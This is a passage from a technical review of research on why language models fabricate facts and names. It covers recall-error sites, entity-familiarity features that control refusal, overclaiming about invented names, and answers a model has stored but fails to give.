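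The studies above mostly examined correct answers, but Yu and colleagues looked for the source of wrong ones. They gave three models about 80,000 prompts. For every error, they applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the subject's last token and recorded the right answer's best rank across all layers.

If the right answer never entered the top 1% of the vocabulary (the top 320 tokens in Llama-2), they attributed the error to poor attribute knowledge in the lower layers. If it did, they blamed attention in the upper layers for failing to select it. They call the first type enrichment hallucinations and the second extraction hallucinations. Simpler names are "early-site" and "late-site" errors.

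| | Llama-2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Early-site share of errors | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Late-site share of errors | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

Yu and colleagues supported the division with a patching experiment. They added noise to the subject until the model preferred the right answer, then swapped internal states between the noisy and original runs. Lower MLPs contributed most to early-site errors, and upper attention layers contributed most to late-site errors.

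The two types also differed in ways that did not depend on the cutoff. The subject's embedding was more closely related to both answers in late-site errors (1.69 for the wrong answer and 1.17 for the right one) than in early-site errors (0.81 and 0.47). Late-site errors were also easier to correct with noise, which failed to make the model prefer the right answer in 45% of attempts, compared with 86% for early-site errors. Both differences fit the idea that late-site errors are selection failures, in which the model narrowly favors a strong associate of the subject over the right answer.

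The shares in the table are less convincing, because the 1% cutoff is lenient. If the state for a little-known person contains only "Norwegian", that might be enough to lift dozens of Norwegian towns, including Molde, into the top 320 in at least one of Llama-2's 32 layers. The error would then count as late-site even though the model had never stored the birthplace. Ruling this out would require checking how often *wrong* towns also reach the top 1%. Cheang and colleagues' stricter test, which measured whether the name drove the wrong answer, classed only 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors as associated with the name. The models and prompts differ, but the gap between 16% and 78% suggests that the choice of threshold matters a lot.

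A model may have encoded a fact even when the error appears at an early site, because the logit lens works poorly on low layers and the fact might be in an attention head or on one of Hochman and colleagues' second routes. A familiar name doesn't show that the fact was encoded, since a model can have internal features that mark a person as known without having stored where that person was born.

### Right answers without recall

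Researchers usually choose prompts for recall experiments that the model answers correctly. But a model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" either because it stored the fact or because the name looks Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 facts that Meng and colleagues had collected for GPT-2 XL, all of which it completes correctly. They judged that 510 answers probably relied on surface cues and 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised.

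They built new sets of prompts to separate four cases:

- *Exact recall*: the answer is correct and stable across rewordings, the subject is well known, and no surface cue gives the answer away.
- *Heuristics*: the answer is stable, but the subject is an invented person, so the model can only be using cues such as the sound of the name.
- *Guesswork*: the answer has the right type but is not stable across rewordings.
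- *Generic language modelling*: the next word is not a fact at all.

Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL gave different results for exact recall, heuristics and guesswork. Only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle MLPs at the subject's last token, the early site that Meng and colleagues found. Heuristics had no decisive site. In guesswork, late layers at the final token mattered most, and Saynova and colleagues suggest that MLPs there promote the answer. Chughtai and colleagues found that MLPs in Pythia similarly promoted typical answers of the right type at the final token. Late MLP activity at that position may therefore be a sign that the model is filling in an answer, although neither study tested this on wrong answers.

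Saynova and colleagues then mixed 330 cases of exact recall with 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork. The average peaked at the early site, as in the classic result, although 67% of the cases were not recall. For example, if restoring the early site recovers 30% of the lost probability in exact recall but only 3% in the other cases, the average is about 12%. That still looks like a peak, and a reader would conclude that the early site matters for facts in general when it matters for only a third of them.

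The same problem may affect the attention results. Blocking the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 80% in exact recall and 40% in guesswork. Geva and colleagues found a 60% drop, halfway between the two, using prompts from the same collection as Meng's. Saynova and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the earlier results came from mixtures. Their categories are also imperfect, because they used Wikipedia page views to estimate what a model had memorised, and the exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL covers only 191 facts.

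Hochman and colleagues also drew on this collection and kept the prompts that their models answered correctly. Some of the very short routes they found may therefore belong to answers that a model can guess from a name, such as a person's mother tongue. The results for errors need the same caution, because the correct answers are a poor baseline for successful recall if many of them are guesses.

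### Facts that arrive too late

Some questions require a model to recall two facts in sequence. To name the county where Aasheim was born, a model must first recall that Aasheim was born in Molde, then that Molde is in Møre og Romsdal. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to find John Lennon before it can find Yoko Ono. They removed prompts that a model could answer with part of the question missing, which excludes many of the guesses that worried Saynova and colleagues.

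They focused on questions the model got wrong even though it answered each half correctly on its own. The model had therefore stored both facts but failed to retrieve the second when the halves were combined. To find the intermediate answer, they used Patchscopes, which copies a hidden state into a separate prompt that gets the model to name what the state represents. Across six models, the intermediate answer (John Lennon in the example) was readable at the end of the first half of the question in 41–78% of cases, mostly in the early layers. The final answer usually appeared later, at the last token.

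Biran and colleagues reasoned that the first answer sometimes arrives after the layers that could supply the second fact. So they copied a hidden state from a later layer back to an earlier one at the same token and reran the layers from there. For up to 66% of the failures, some choice of the two layers produced the correct answer.

This is strong evidence that many of the failures were retrieval failures. The 66% figure overstates how many a user could fix, because the researchers needed the right answer to identify the best pair of layers. A 32-layer model has almost 500 such pairs, and some may produce the right answer by luck. The evidence on timing is mixed. The intermediate answer appeared later in failures than in successes in four of the six models, most clearly in LLaMA 3 8B (layer 11.9 versus 8.9), but slightly earlier in the other two.

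### Rebuilding a name from one state

Experiments on recall often measure only the first token of the answer. Geva and colleagues, for example, counted "Wash" as the attribute when the full answer was Washington. Fabricated references and packages have longer names, so it also matters whether a model holds a name as a unit or only as a series of tokens.

In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) took the hidden state of a name's last token in a sentence and gave it back to the same model, along with one trained vector that prompts the model to write out the name. The best models rebuilt up to 65% of names exactly from that state. The share was only 9% for random three-token sequences, so the models represent names differently from arbitrary text. States from the middle layers worked best, and how often a name occurred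 in training text mattered more than its length. When the model also had the original sentence to copy from, it reproduced 93% of names.

Failed attempts typically resembled the original name in meaning. A fabricated name that is close in meaning to a real one might therefore come from a state that represents the right entity but does not hold its full name. This is most likely for rare names, such as those of little-known authors. The experiment doesn't prove that this happens in ordinary answers, because the models had just read each name rather than recalling it from a question.

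A model can also produce the right tokens for a name in the wrong order. When Morand and colleagues averaged the input embeddings of a name's tokens, which discards their order, the model reproduced "ITALY" as "YALIT". A researcher who saw only the output might mistake this for a spelling error.

### Comparison with human word retrieval

The early and late sites do different work from the two steps of human word retrieval, which go from meaning to word and then from word to sounds. A person naming a picture starts from a meaning and retrieves a name, while most recall experiments give the model a name and test whether it retrieves a fact about it. Selecting Molde over Moss at the late site is closer to choosing a word, the first human step, than to assembling its sounds.

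A real match would require a hidden state that determines which name the model will produce but not how it is spelled. Researchers could copy such a state into a Russian prompt and get the same town's name in Cyrillic. A match would also require two kinds of damage, one that changes Molde to Moss and another that changes it to "Molge" while the hidden state still specifies Molde.

Some evidence supports the first requirement. Dumas and colleagues, cited in *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026), copied states between translation prompts and argued that a model's concepts are separable from the output language. *Before the Word* also reports an experiment that gave three small models descriptions of 200 objects that omitted their names. In the middle layers, the state after a description was much more similar to the state for the correct name than to the states for ten control names.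 On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.27, the best layers scored between 0.76 and 0.91.

The crucial cases were objects that a model could not name even though it could choose the right description for the word. If these cases were like a human tip-of-the-tongue state, the meaning would be intact and only the word's form would be missing. Their similarity scores did not differ significantly from those for objects the model could name. But in all three models, copying the description's states into another prompt raised the probability of the correct name less than it did for objects the model could name. Cárdenas Piepereit interprets this as name information that is reduced but not absent. We would also expect this result if a single process were weaker for some words.

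Hochman and colleagues offer evidence against a separate naming stage. Using Patchscopes, they could read the subject's full name from the states along the main recall route for only 12.9% of facts in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. The models still recalled the facts, so they apparently did not need a state from which they could spell out the name. However, Patchscopes can miss information. In Cárdenas Piepereit's experiment, it performed near chance on the same states where the similarity measure found a clear signal.

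The closest evidence for the second requirement comes from Roll and colleagues' damaged models, whose symptoms depended on which layers were damaged. But when those models produced a wrong form, nobody knew which word they had been about to produce. Yang and colleagues knew the target word because they used a picture-naming test, but they used only one kind of damage.

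## The internal signal for familiar names

A model asked about Aasheim sometimes replies that it has no information about her. To do this reliably, it needs some internal signal that separates names it has stored facts about from names it hasn't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal with sparse autoencoders and found some features that respond almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones.

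### Finding the features

They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two open models from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the entities in between. For each feature, they measured how often it was active at the last token of a name:

separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

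To find features for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked features by their worst score across the four types, because a feature that works for players but not for songs might only have to do with basketball. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers, around layer 9 of 26 in the smaller model. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

The top unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on "Wilson Brown", a player who does not exist. It is also active on near copies of famous names, such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". So a fabricated name can register as unfamiliar even when it differs from a real one by a single word.

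Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model by adding a feature's direction to the hidden state while the model ran. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it could also make the model refuse a question about a well-known player. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in the example of Wilson Brown it replaced a refusal with invented facts. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights reduced refusals much more. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama.

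The features also affect recall. On the staged account, attention in later layers extracts an attribute from the subject's hidden state. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the extracting heads attend less to the name, even for known entities. A model could therefore have Aasheim's birthplace in its weights but fail to retrieve it if her name registers as unfamiliar, because the heads that should extract "Molde" may attend very little to the state that contains it.

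### Refusing by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how features of this kind interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, which map how strongly each feature raises or lowers the activation of others on a particular prompt. One test used Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "pickleball". When the researchers asked it which sport he plays in the chat assistant format, its reply was an apology that it could find no record of him.

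The graphs suggest that refusal is the assistant's default:

1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. The tokens of a name activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. If the name is one the model has learned, such as Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress both groups.
4. With the refusal suppressed, the features that favour a particular answer determine the output.

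Even for Batkin, sport-related features push the model towards naming a sport, but the refusal outweighs them. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

The reverse experiments gave less clear results. Suppressing the known-answer features for Jordan sometimes produced vague words such as "Hypothetical", but activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

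### A familiar author and the wrong paper

The researchers also asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

Some of the known-entity and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they partly suppressed the refusal. When the researchers reduced their activity enough, the model refused to answer. Karpathy's name was familiar enough for the model to attempt an answer, but the model did not have the right one available.

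This explains the checking failure better than it explains the title. The ImageNet paper is real and closely tied to Karpathy's field, so the model may have produced it from a stored association. The trace doesn't show whether the model has also stored one of Karpathy's own papers. If it has, it failed to retrieve that paper or selected a competing title. If it hasn't, the error is like answering "Moss" without ever having stored Aasheim's birthplace.

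### Where fabrications should cluster

If familiarity controls refusal, a model should fabricate most about names it has seen often but has few facts about. Leaving aside lucky guesses, at each level of familiarity

share of invented answers = share of questions answered × share of those with no stored fact

As a name becomes more familiar, the model answers more often, but it also has more facts. The numbers in this table are made up.

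| Name | Questions answered | Fact missing | Invented answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Half-known | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| Famous | 98% | 10% | 9.8% |

The peak in fabrications for moderately familiar names depends on refusals. A model that answered every question would invent 95% of its answers about obscure names, 60% about moderately familiar names and 10% about well-known names.

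Models that never refuse behave roughly this way. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) sorted 1,200 Polish people and cities into ten groups by their Wikipedia page views. Bielik-11B, a Polish model, never refused on the test portion of this set. Its share of correct answers rose from 6% in the least-viewed group to 68% in the most-viewed.

Results from models that do refuse support parts of the prediction. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* measured how widely models recognise names.

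The 2026 paper reports frequent refusals for little-known groups and almost none for universally known ones, although some models never refused and wrote a confident biography for anyone. Wang and Song (2026) tested famous names in *When the Text Is Silent*. They gave three models short texts about people who shared a celebrity's name and told the models to label only what the text supported. Given a sentence about Sheryl Crow's long walks and vegetable garden, GPT-5.6 Luna labeled her occupation as entertainment. It supplied the celebrity's occupation in 17% of such cases and never did so for made-up names. Of its 359 unsupported labels for occupation, age and country, 354 were true of the celebrity. The name prompted the model to answer when it should have abstained, but the model nearly always recalled the facts correctly for people this famous.

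The middle of the scale is harder to test, because the test needs a model that refuses and a separate measure of which facts the model has stored. Cheang and colleagues come closest to such a test. In LLaMA-3-8B, errors driven by the person's name made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% about the most popular. Over the same range, other errors fell from 94% to 34%. They then trained the model to refuse, using examples of these other errors. The trained model refused 82% of new questions that had led to such errors, but only 28% of those that had led to name-driven errors. It refused questions it had answered correctly at about the same rate (29.5%).

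Together, these figures give a rough estimate of how refusal training changes the distribution of errors. Before training, the model was wrong on 95% of the least popular subjects and 48% of the most popular. If the refusal rates are the same at every level of popularity, it would still give wrong answers to about 18% of questions on the least popular subjects and 16% on the most popular. Refusals would therefore remove most of the gap in error rates, and name-driven errors would make up over 60% of the remaining errors on the most popular subjects. This fits the prediction, but it doesn't show a peak in the middle of the popularity range.

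Familiarity does not seem to determine which wrong answer a model gives. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions with two candidate scientists, one right and one wrong. In every setting, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, and in one Claude setting the error rate fell from 34.2% to 17.4%. A general bias toward famous names should have produced more errors in those cases. The paper attributes the errors to specific associations, such as a scientist's link to an institution or award.

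### Unknown names that still get answers

Models also answer some questions about names they cannot know. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four small models about invented subjects, with 200 prompts for each of 15 relations. When asked for the constellation of a made-up star, Bolo-03459, a model answered Scorpius. All the subjects were unfamiliar, so familiarity cannot easily explain why models answered some kinds of question and refused others.

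Lu and colleagues propose that it depends on how easily the model can compute an answer of the right type. For each relation, they used real examples to fit a single formula that turns the subject's vector **s** into an estimate of the answer's vector:

estimated answer = *W***s** + **b**

Lu and colleagues scored each relation by how much closer the formula's estimate came to the true answer's vector than **s** did. The better the formula worked, the more often models invented an answer instead of refusing, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. A simpler explanation is that relations differ in how many answers are possible, since there are few constellations but a chief executive could have any of a huge number of names. Lu and colleagues found that their score adds some predictive power beyond such differences, but they could not fully separate the two effects.

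Refusal also depends on the subject of the question. In Brzezinka's tests, Gemma-4-12B refused 52–64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. Familiarity is therefore one of several influences on refusal, and the prediction of a peak at half-known names holds only when the type of question stays the same.

### Claiming to know invented names

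People sometimes claim to know things that do not exist, which psychologists call overclaiming. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) describes a questionnaire that measures it with fake terms such as "choraline", which some people claim to know, perhaps because it sounds like chlorine. The questionnaire treats such claims as attempts to look good. But a person could also mistake a resemblance for knowledge, which is closer to what happened with Karpathy's name. A GPT model made no errors on the questionnaire in two sessions, and the researchers stopped using the questionnaire.

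Newer models overclaim on people's names. Wang and Song showed names without any context to three models, told the models not to guess, and asked whether they recognised a specific person. The table gives the share of names each model claimed to recognise.

| Name | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public figure | 92.7% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Made up, with a public figure's first name | 4.0% | 13.8% | 18.5% |
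| Made up, with a public figure's surname | 3.3% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Made up, unrelated | 5.1% | 14.5% | 19.9% |

Some of these claims may be correct. Wang and Song removed names that belonged to notable people, but a made-up name can still match a minor politician or athlete, so the rates are upper limits on overclaiming.

Sharing a celebrity's surname lowered the rate in all three models. It should have raised the rate if familiar parts made a name seem known, as "choraline" suggests. In contrast, GPT-4o readily accepted blended species and medicine names in the test by Bang and colleagues. The parts of those names often carry meaning, whereas a surname reveals little about who someone is.

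### Steering newer models

Brzezinka repeated the steering experiment on Gemma-4-12B with 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. The steering direction was the average difference between the model's hidden states for well-known names and for the rest. Without steering, the model refused 24% of questions about well-known athletes, 81% about obscure ones and 64% about invented ones. Steering it towards "unfamiliar" made it refuse every question about well-known athletes. Steering it towards "familiar" removed every refusal for the other two groups, and the model wrote fluent biographies of the invented athletes. Random directions of the same size produced only garbled text. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, also report directions that change how a model responds to questions about unknown entities.

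These experiments show that researchers can control refusal through a familiarity direction, but not that doing so makes a model more reliable. Pushing the model towards "unfamiliar" shifts every name the same way, so it blocks correct answers as well as fabrications. A better-calibrated model would refuse more often when it lacks the fact and less often when it has it.

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, tested this in 2026 on Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained to reason. The best single sparse autoencoder feature distinguished known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen known name scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A plain probe on the hidden states reached 0.887. The uncertainty ranges overlap (0.731–0.898 and 0.823–0.941), and Vicentino treats the two as statistically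 indistinguishable. The sparse autoencoder made the signal easier to interpret but did not improve detection. As in the original finding, the signal was strongest in the middle layers.

Steering with the single feature did not improve calibration. Removing 200 features at once had a much larger effect than removing 200 random ones, but it made answers about known entities worse. When another model checked them, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and correct ones had fallen from 8% to none. About half of the increase in wrong answers replaced correct answers, and the rest replaced responses that were neither right nor wrong, presumably refusals. Without that check, the larger effect could have been mistaken for success. Since the model was correct only 8% of the time to begin with, "known" can't have meant that it could answer the questions.

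### Self-knowledge or name frequency

In the conference abstract of *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues write that their work "shows that models can have self-knowledge". In the full paper's abstract, they write more cautiously that the features suggest models "might have" it. The features do track something about the model's own abilities, since the researchers defined known entities by what the model answered correctly. It is unclear whether the features represent what the model knows or only how often it has seen a name.

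How often a name appears in training text explains much of the evidence. Frequent names usually come with more facts, so a frequency signal would also predict correct answers. "Turquoise Submarine" would register as unfamiliar because those words rarely occur together. In Cheang and colleagues' tests on LLaMA, Wikipedia page views alone separated correct answers from errors that were not driven by the name, with an AUROC of 0.87, while probes on hidden states reached 0.91–0.93. When the errors were name-driven, page views separated them from correct answers no better than guessing (0.48), and the best probe reached only 0.69.

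Brzezinka found that the familiarity signal rose with page views in models trained heavily on Polish text, but hardly at all in the Gemma and Qwen models. Two models could be compared before and after extra training on Polish, and their correlations with page views rose from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.19 to 0.36, as one would expect if the signal reflects exposure. In two of the models, familiarity still helped to predict errors after accounting for page views and subject area. The signal could reflect knowledge beyond how often a name appeared in the training text, but page views are an imperfect measure of that frequency.

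Small models show most clearly that a model can recognise a name without being able to answer questions about it correctly. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four Bielik models on famous and invented athletes. Probes separated the two groups almost perfectly in every model, with AUROCs of at least 0.99. But the smallest model gave consistently correct answers about only 6 of 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for 33, under a judging rule that allowed harmless omissions. The models almost never used the signal to abstain, refusing only twice across 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes.

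Self-reports are also weak evidence of self-knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering changed this only slightly. They did find a feature in an earlier Gemma model that was more active before wrong answers than before correct ones. Its AUROC was 0.73, so it gives some warning of errors but misses many. The feature is also active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

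Training a model on two sets of invented people could separate frequency from knowledge. One set would appear thousands of times in attendance lists that give no facts about them, and the other a few times in detailed biographies. If the known-entity feature responded more strongly to the people from the lists, it would be measuring how often the model had seen a name.

### Checking before there is an answer

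Clinical theories of confabulation say that much of the checking happens after retrieval, and even Schnider's early filter acts on a memory that is already active. The familiarity signal operates earlier, on the name in the question. The signal at the end of "Ingrid Aasheim" is the same whether the prompt then asks about her birthplace or her favourite flower, and whether the model then writes "Molde" or "Moss".

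Brzezinka compared the familiarity probe with semantic entropy, a later check that uses the answers themselves by measuring how much five samples differ in meaning. Across four models, semantic entropy predicted which real entities a model would get wrong, with AUROCs of 0.76–0.81. The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.91, but the lowest figure is misleading because the judge often counted Gemma's refusals as correct. None of the differences between the best and second-best methods was statistically reliable.

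With fabricated references and packages, the unfamiliar name is in the answer, and the question may contain no name. The same signal could still help if something reads it as the model writes. Brzezinka notes that Obeso and colleagues used entity familiarity in 2025 to detect invented entities during long answers. The signal may also explain how some models can reject their own invented packages, as Spracklen and colleagues found, since asking about a package puts its name in the question. But when a model writes a title, the signal for the whole title arrives only with the last token, when the title is already in the answer. A model that does not draft or revise can then only add a correction.

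## Answers a model stores but does not give

A name can register as familiar even though the model has stored nothing that answers the question. A model can also answer wrongly when the right answer is stored in its weights. Researchers look for these stored answers in the model's responses to other prompts, its output probabilities and its hidden states.

### Profiles of 2,150 facts

Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and wrote ten questions for each fact. One example is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

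Two of the ten questions test encoding by having the model continue the paragraph from "along with bassist" or answer a question about it. Four test knowledge without the paragraph. Two of these ask for the bassist in different words (direct questions), and two ask which band he formed (reverse questions). The remaining four are multiple-choice versions.

Thirteen models answered every question eight times, both with and without thinking. Thinking is the text a model writes to work towards an answer. A model has encoded a fact if more than half of its gradable answers to either encoding question are right without thinking. It knows the fact only if more than half of its gradable answers to each of the four knowledge questions are right. Together, the two definitions give five profiles.

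| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

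Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded but failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts. Thinking recovered 58% of these facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 64% for GPT-5, and between 40% and 65% across the models trained to think. It recovered less than 20% of the facts that models had not encoded, which suggests that it mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. The models trained to think also gave the right answer more consistently with thinking, so the gain did not come just from trying more varied guesses.

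Rare facts were harder to recall than to encode. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed pages.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at one of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. If only the direct questions counted, it would fail on 17% of encoded facts instead of 35%. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, so the models could usually recognise a link in the reverse direction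 even when they failed to recall it.

### Whether finishing a passage proves storage

A model might finish the sentence about Love and Money by guessing the name or inferring it from the rest of the paragraph. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this, so they measured encoding with thinking turned off. That doesn't entirely exclude inference, since Biran and colleagues showed that a model can combine two facts within its layers without writing out any reasoning.

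Some evidence suggests that the models were not guessing. The selection process discarded facts that seemed guessable from the passage, and Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts from the same passages. But a larger model could be better at guessing. Passages about events after a model's training cutoff would provide a baseline for guessing, because the model could not have stored those answers.

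Even a high guessing baseline would change the result only modestly. If GPT-5 could guess half of the answers it had not stored, the correction for guessing used for near misses would lower its encoding rate from 95.3% of the facts to (0.953 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 91%. At most 5 of the 34 percentage points of failed recall would then be facts the model had not stored.

Using Wikipedia probably inflates the encoding rate more. Calderon and colleagues picked facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could also test small models. They dropped a fact if a web search found more than one answer to any of its questions, which may favour well-documented subjects. They also checked by hand 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 as faulty. Checking mainly the failures tends to raise scores, but here it raised them by no more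 than about two points.

Many software packages and journal articles have no Wikipedia page, so the encoding rates are weak evidence of how often a model has stored the real item behind a fabricated reference.

### Ignorance and error

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) sorted errors by whether the model had answered the same question correctly before. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. A model counted as knowing the answer if it was right all six times and as ignorant of it if it was wrong all six times. The researchers set aside the few questions with mixed results.

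The researchers then repeated the known questions with different text in front. One version told the model to be accurate, another imitated a particular kind of person, and a third described a weak student taking a test. The fourth and harshest version began with three other questions answered incorrectly. The models got 4–24% of the known questions wrong, and even the instruction to be accurate led to errors on 4–12%. With that instruction, Llama-3.1-8B gave Greenland's national animal as the Arctic fox instead of the polar bear, and Mistral-7B placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean.

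In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) checked this division by steering the models towards the internal states typical of correct answers. On trivia questions, steering corrected 13–21% of errors made despite knowledge and 5–7% of those attributed to ignorance. In the 2024 study, adding a request for accuracy corrected 9–51% of the first group and 1–3% of the second.

The difference supports the division less than it seems to. An error counts as "despite knowledge" only if the model has already given the right answer to another prompt, so many different changes to the prompt should bring back some right answers. Steering also left about four-fifths of these errors uncorrected, so a model may still store the right answer when steering fails to correct its error.

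"Ignorance" is the less reliable label because it is based on six failures with one style of prompt. In the 2025 study, it applied to 31% of Llama-3.1-8B's questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and 64% of those from Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. Calderon and colleagues would count the same error as a recall failure if the model could complete a source passage containing the answer.

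A model's certainty does not separate the two groups either. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* set the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and 10–40% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer were above it. These confident errors also tended to recur across prompts. With Llama on trivia questions, the sets of confident errors from two different prompts overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

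### Probability on the right answer

Yet another prompt can show that an answer is stored, but not whether it was active when the model went wrong. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked for this in the probabilities of the first token. They treated all the accepted names for an answer as one concept *c* and added up the probabilities of their first tokens:

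*P*<sub>mass</sub>(*c*) = sum of *P*(*v* | question) over every token *v* in *S*<sub>*c*</sub>

*S*<sub>*c*</sub> is the set of tokens that can start one of those names, usually 12 to 20 of them. Yeom and colleagues call a wrong final answer a commitment failure if the right answer's mass is at least 0.2. In principle, this is a selection failure.

In the paper's main example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens that begin it include "Saint", with a probability of 0.244, "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115), and minor variants bring the total to 0.501. The token "Mos", which begins "Moscow", has a probability of 0.312. Greedy decoding selects "Mos" because it is the most probable single token, although the right answer's tokens are more probable together. With sampling, about half of the answers would start with one of the right answer's tokens.

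Yeom and colleagues gave short factual questions to models with up to 72 billion parameters. The table shows the smallest and largest of the instruction-tuned models, which were trained further to follow requests. Its percentages are shares of all wrong answers.

| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Wrong from the first token | Shared first token, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 (2.9%) | 372 (13.5%) |
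| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 (6.0%) | 663 (34.7%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 (3.3%) | 317 (12.4%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 (10.2%) | 610 (36.8%) |

The share rises with model size at every threshold tested from 0.1 to 0.4. It is less clear whether the larger models had the right answer active more often.

About 80% of commitment failures start with a token that also starts the right answer, as when a model writes "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". Suppose "Adam" has a probability of 0.60, followed by "Levine" 90% of the time and "Smith" 5% of the time. Adam Levine then has a probability of 0.54 and Adam Smith only 0.03, but the formula assigns Adam Smith 0.60. Any fairly confident wrong answer that shares its first token with the right one passes the threshold, whether or not the model has stored the right one.

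Yeom and colleagues' own proof shows the problem. It says that the mass differs from the model's true belief in an answer by at most

(1 − γ) + (*K* − 1)ε

Here γ is the chance that the model starts that answer with a token in the set, *K* is the number of possible answers, and ε is the highest chance that a competing answer starts with one of the same tokens. For Adam Smith, ε is close to 1 because an answer naming Adam Levine also starts with "Adam", so the bound allows any difference. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity in their limitations section, but their headline range of 16–47% includes these cases.

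Shared first tokens also account for most of the increase in the share of commitment failures as models get larger. In Llama, that share grows by 31 percentage points, 24 of which come from shared first tokens.

The clearer cases, where even the first token is wrong, make up 2.9–10.2% of errors across the instruction-tuned models. These cases are still ambiguous, because the probability on "Saint" may belong to another saint and many names start with "C". The method would work even less well for journal articles, because many titles start with "A", "The" or "On".

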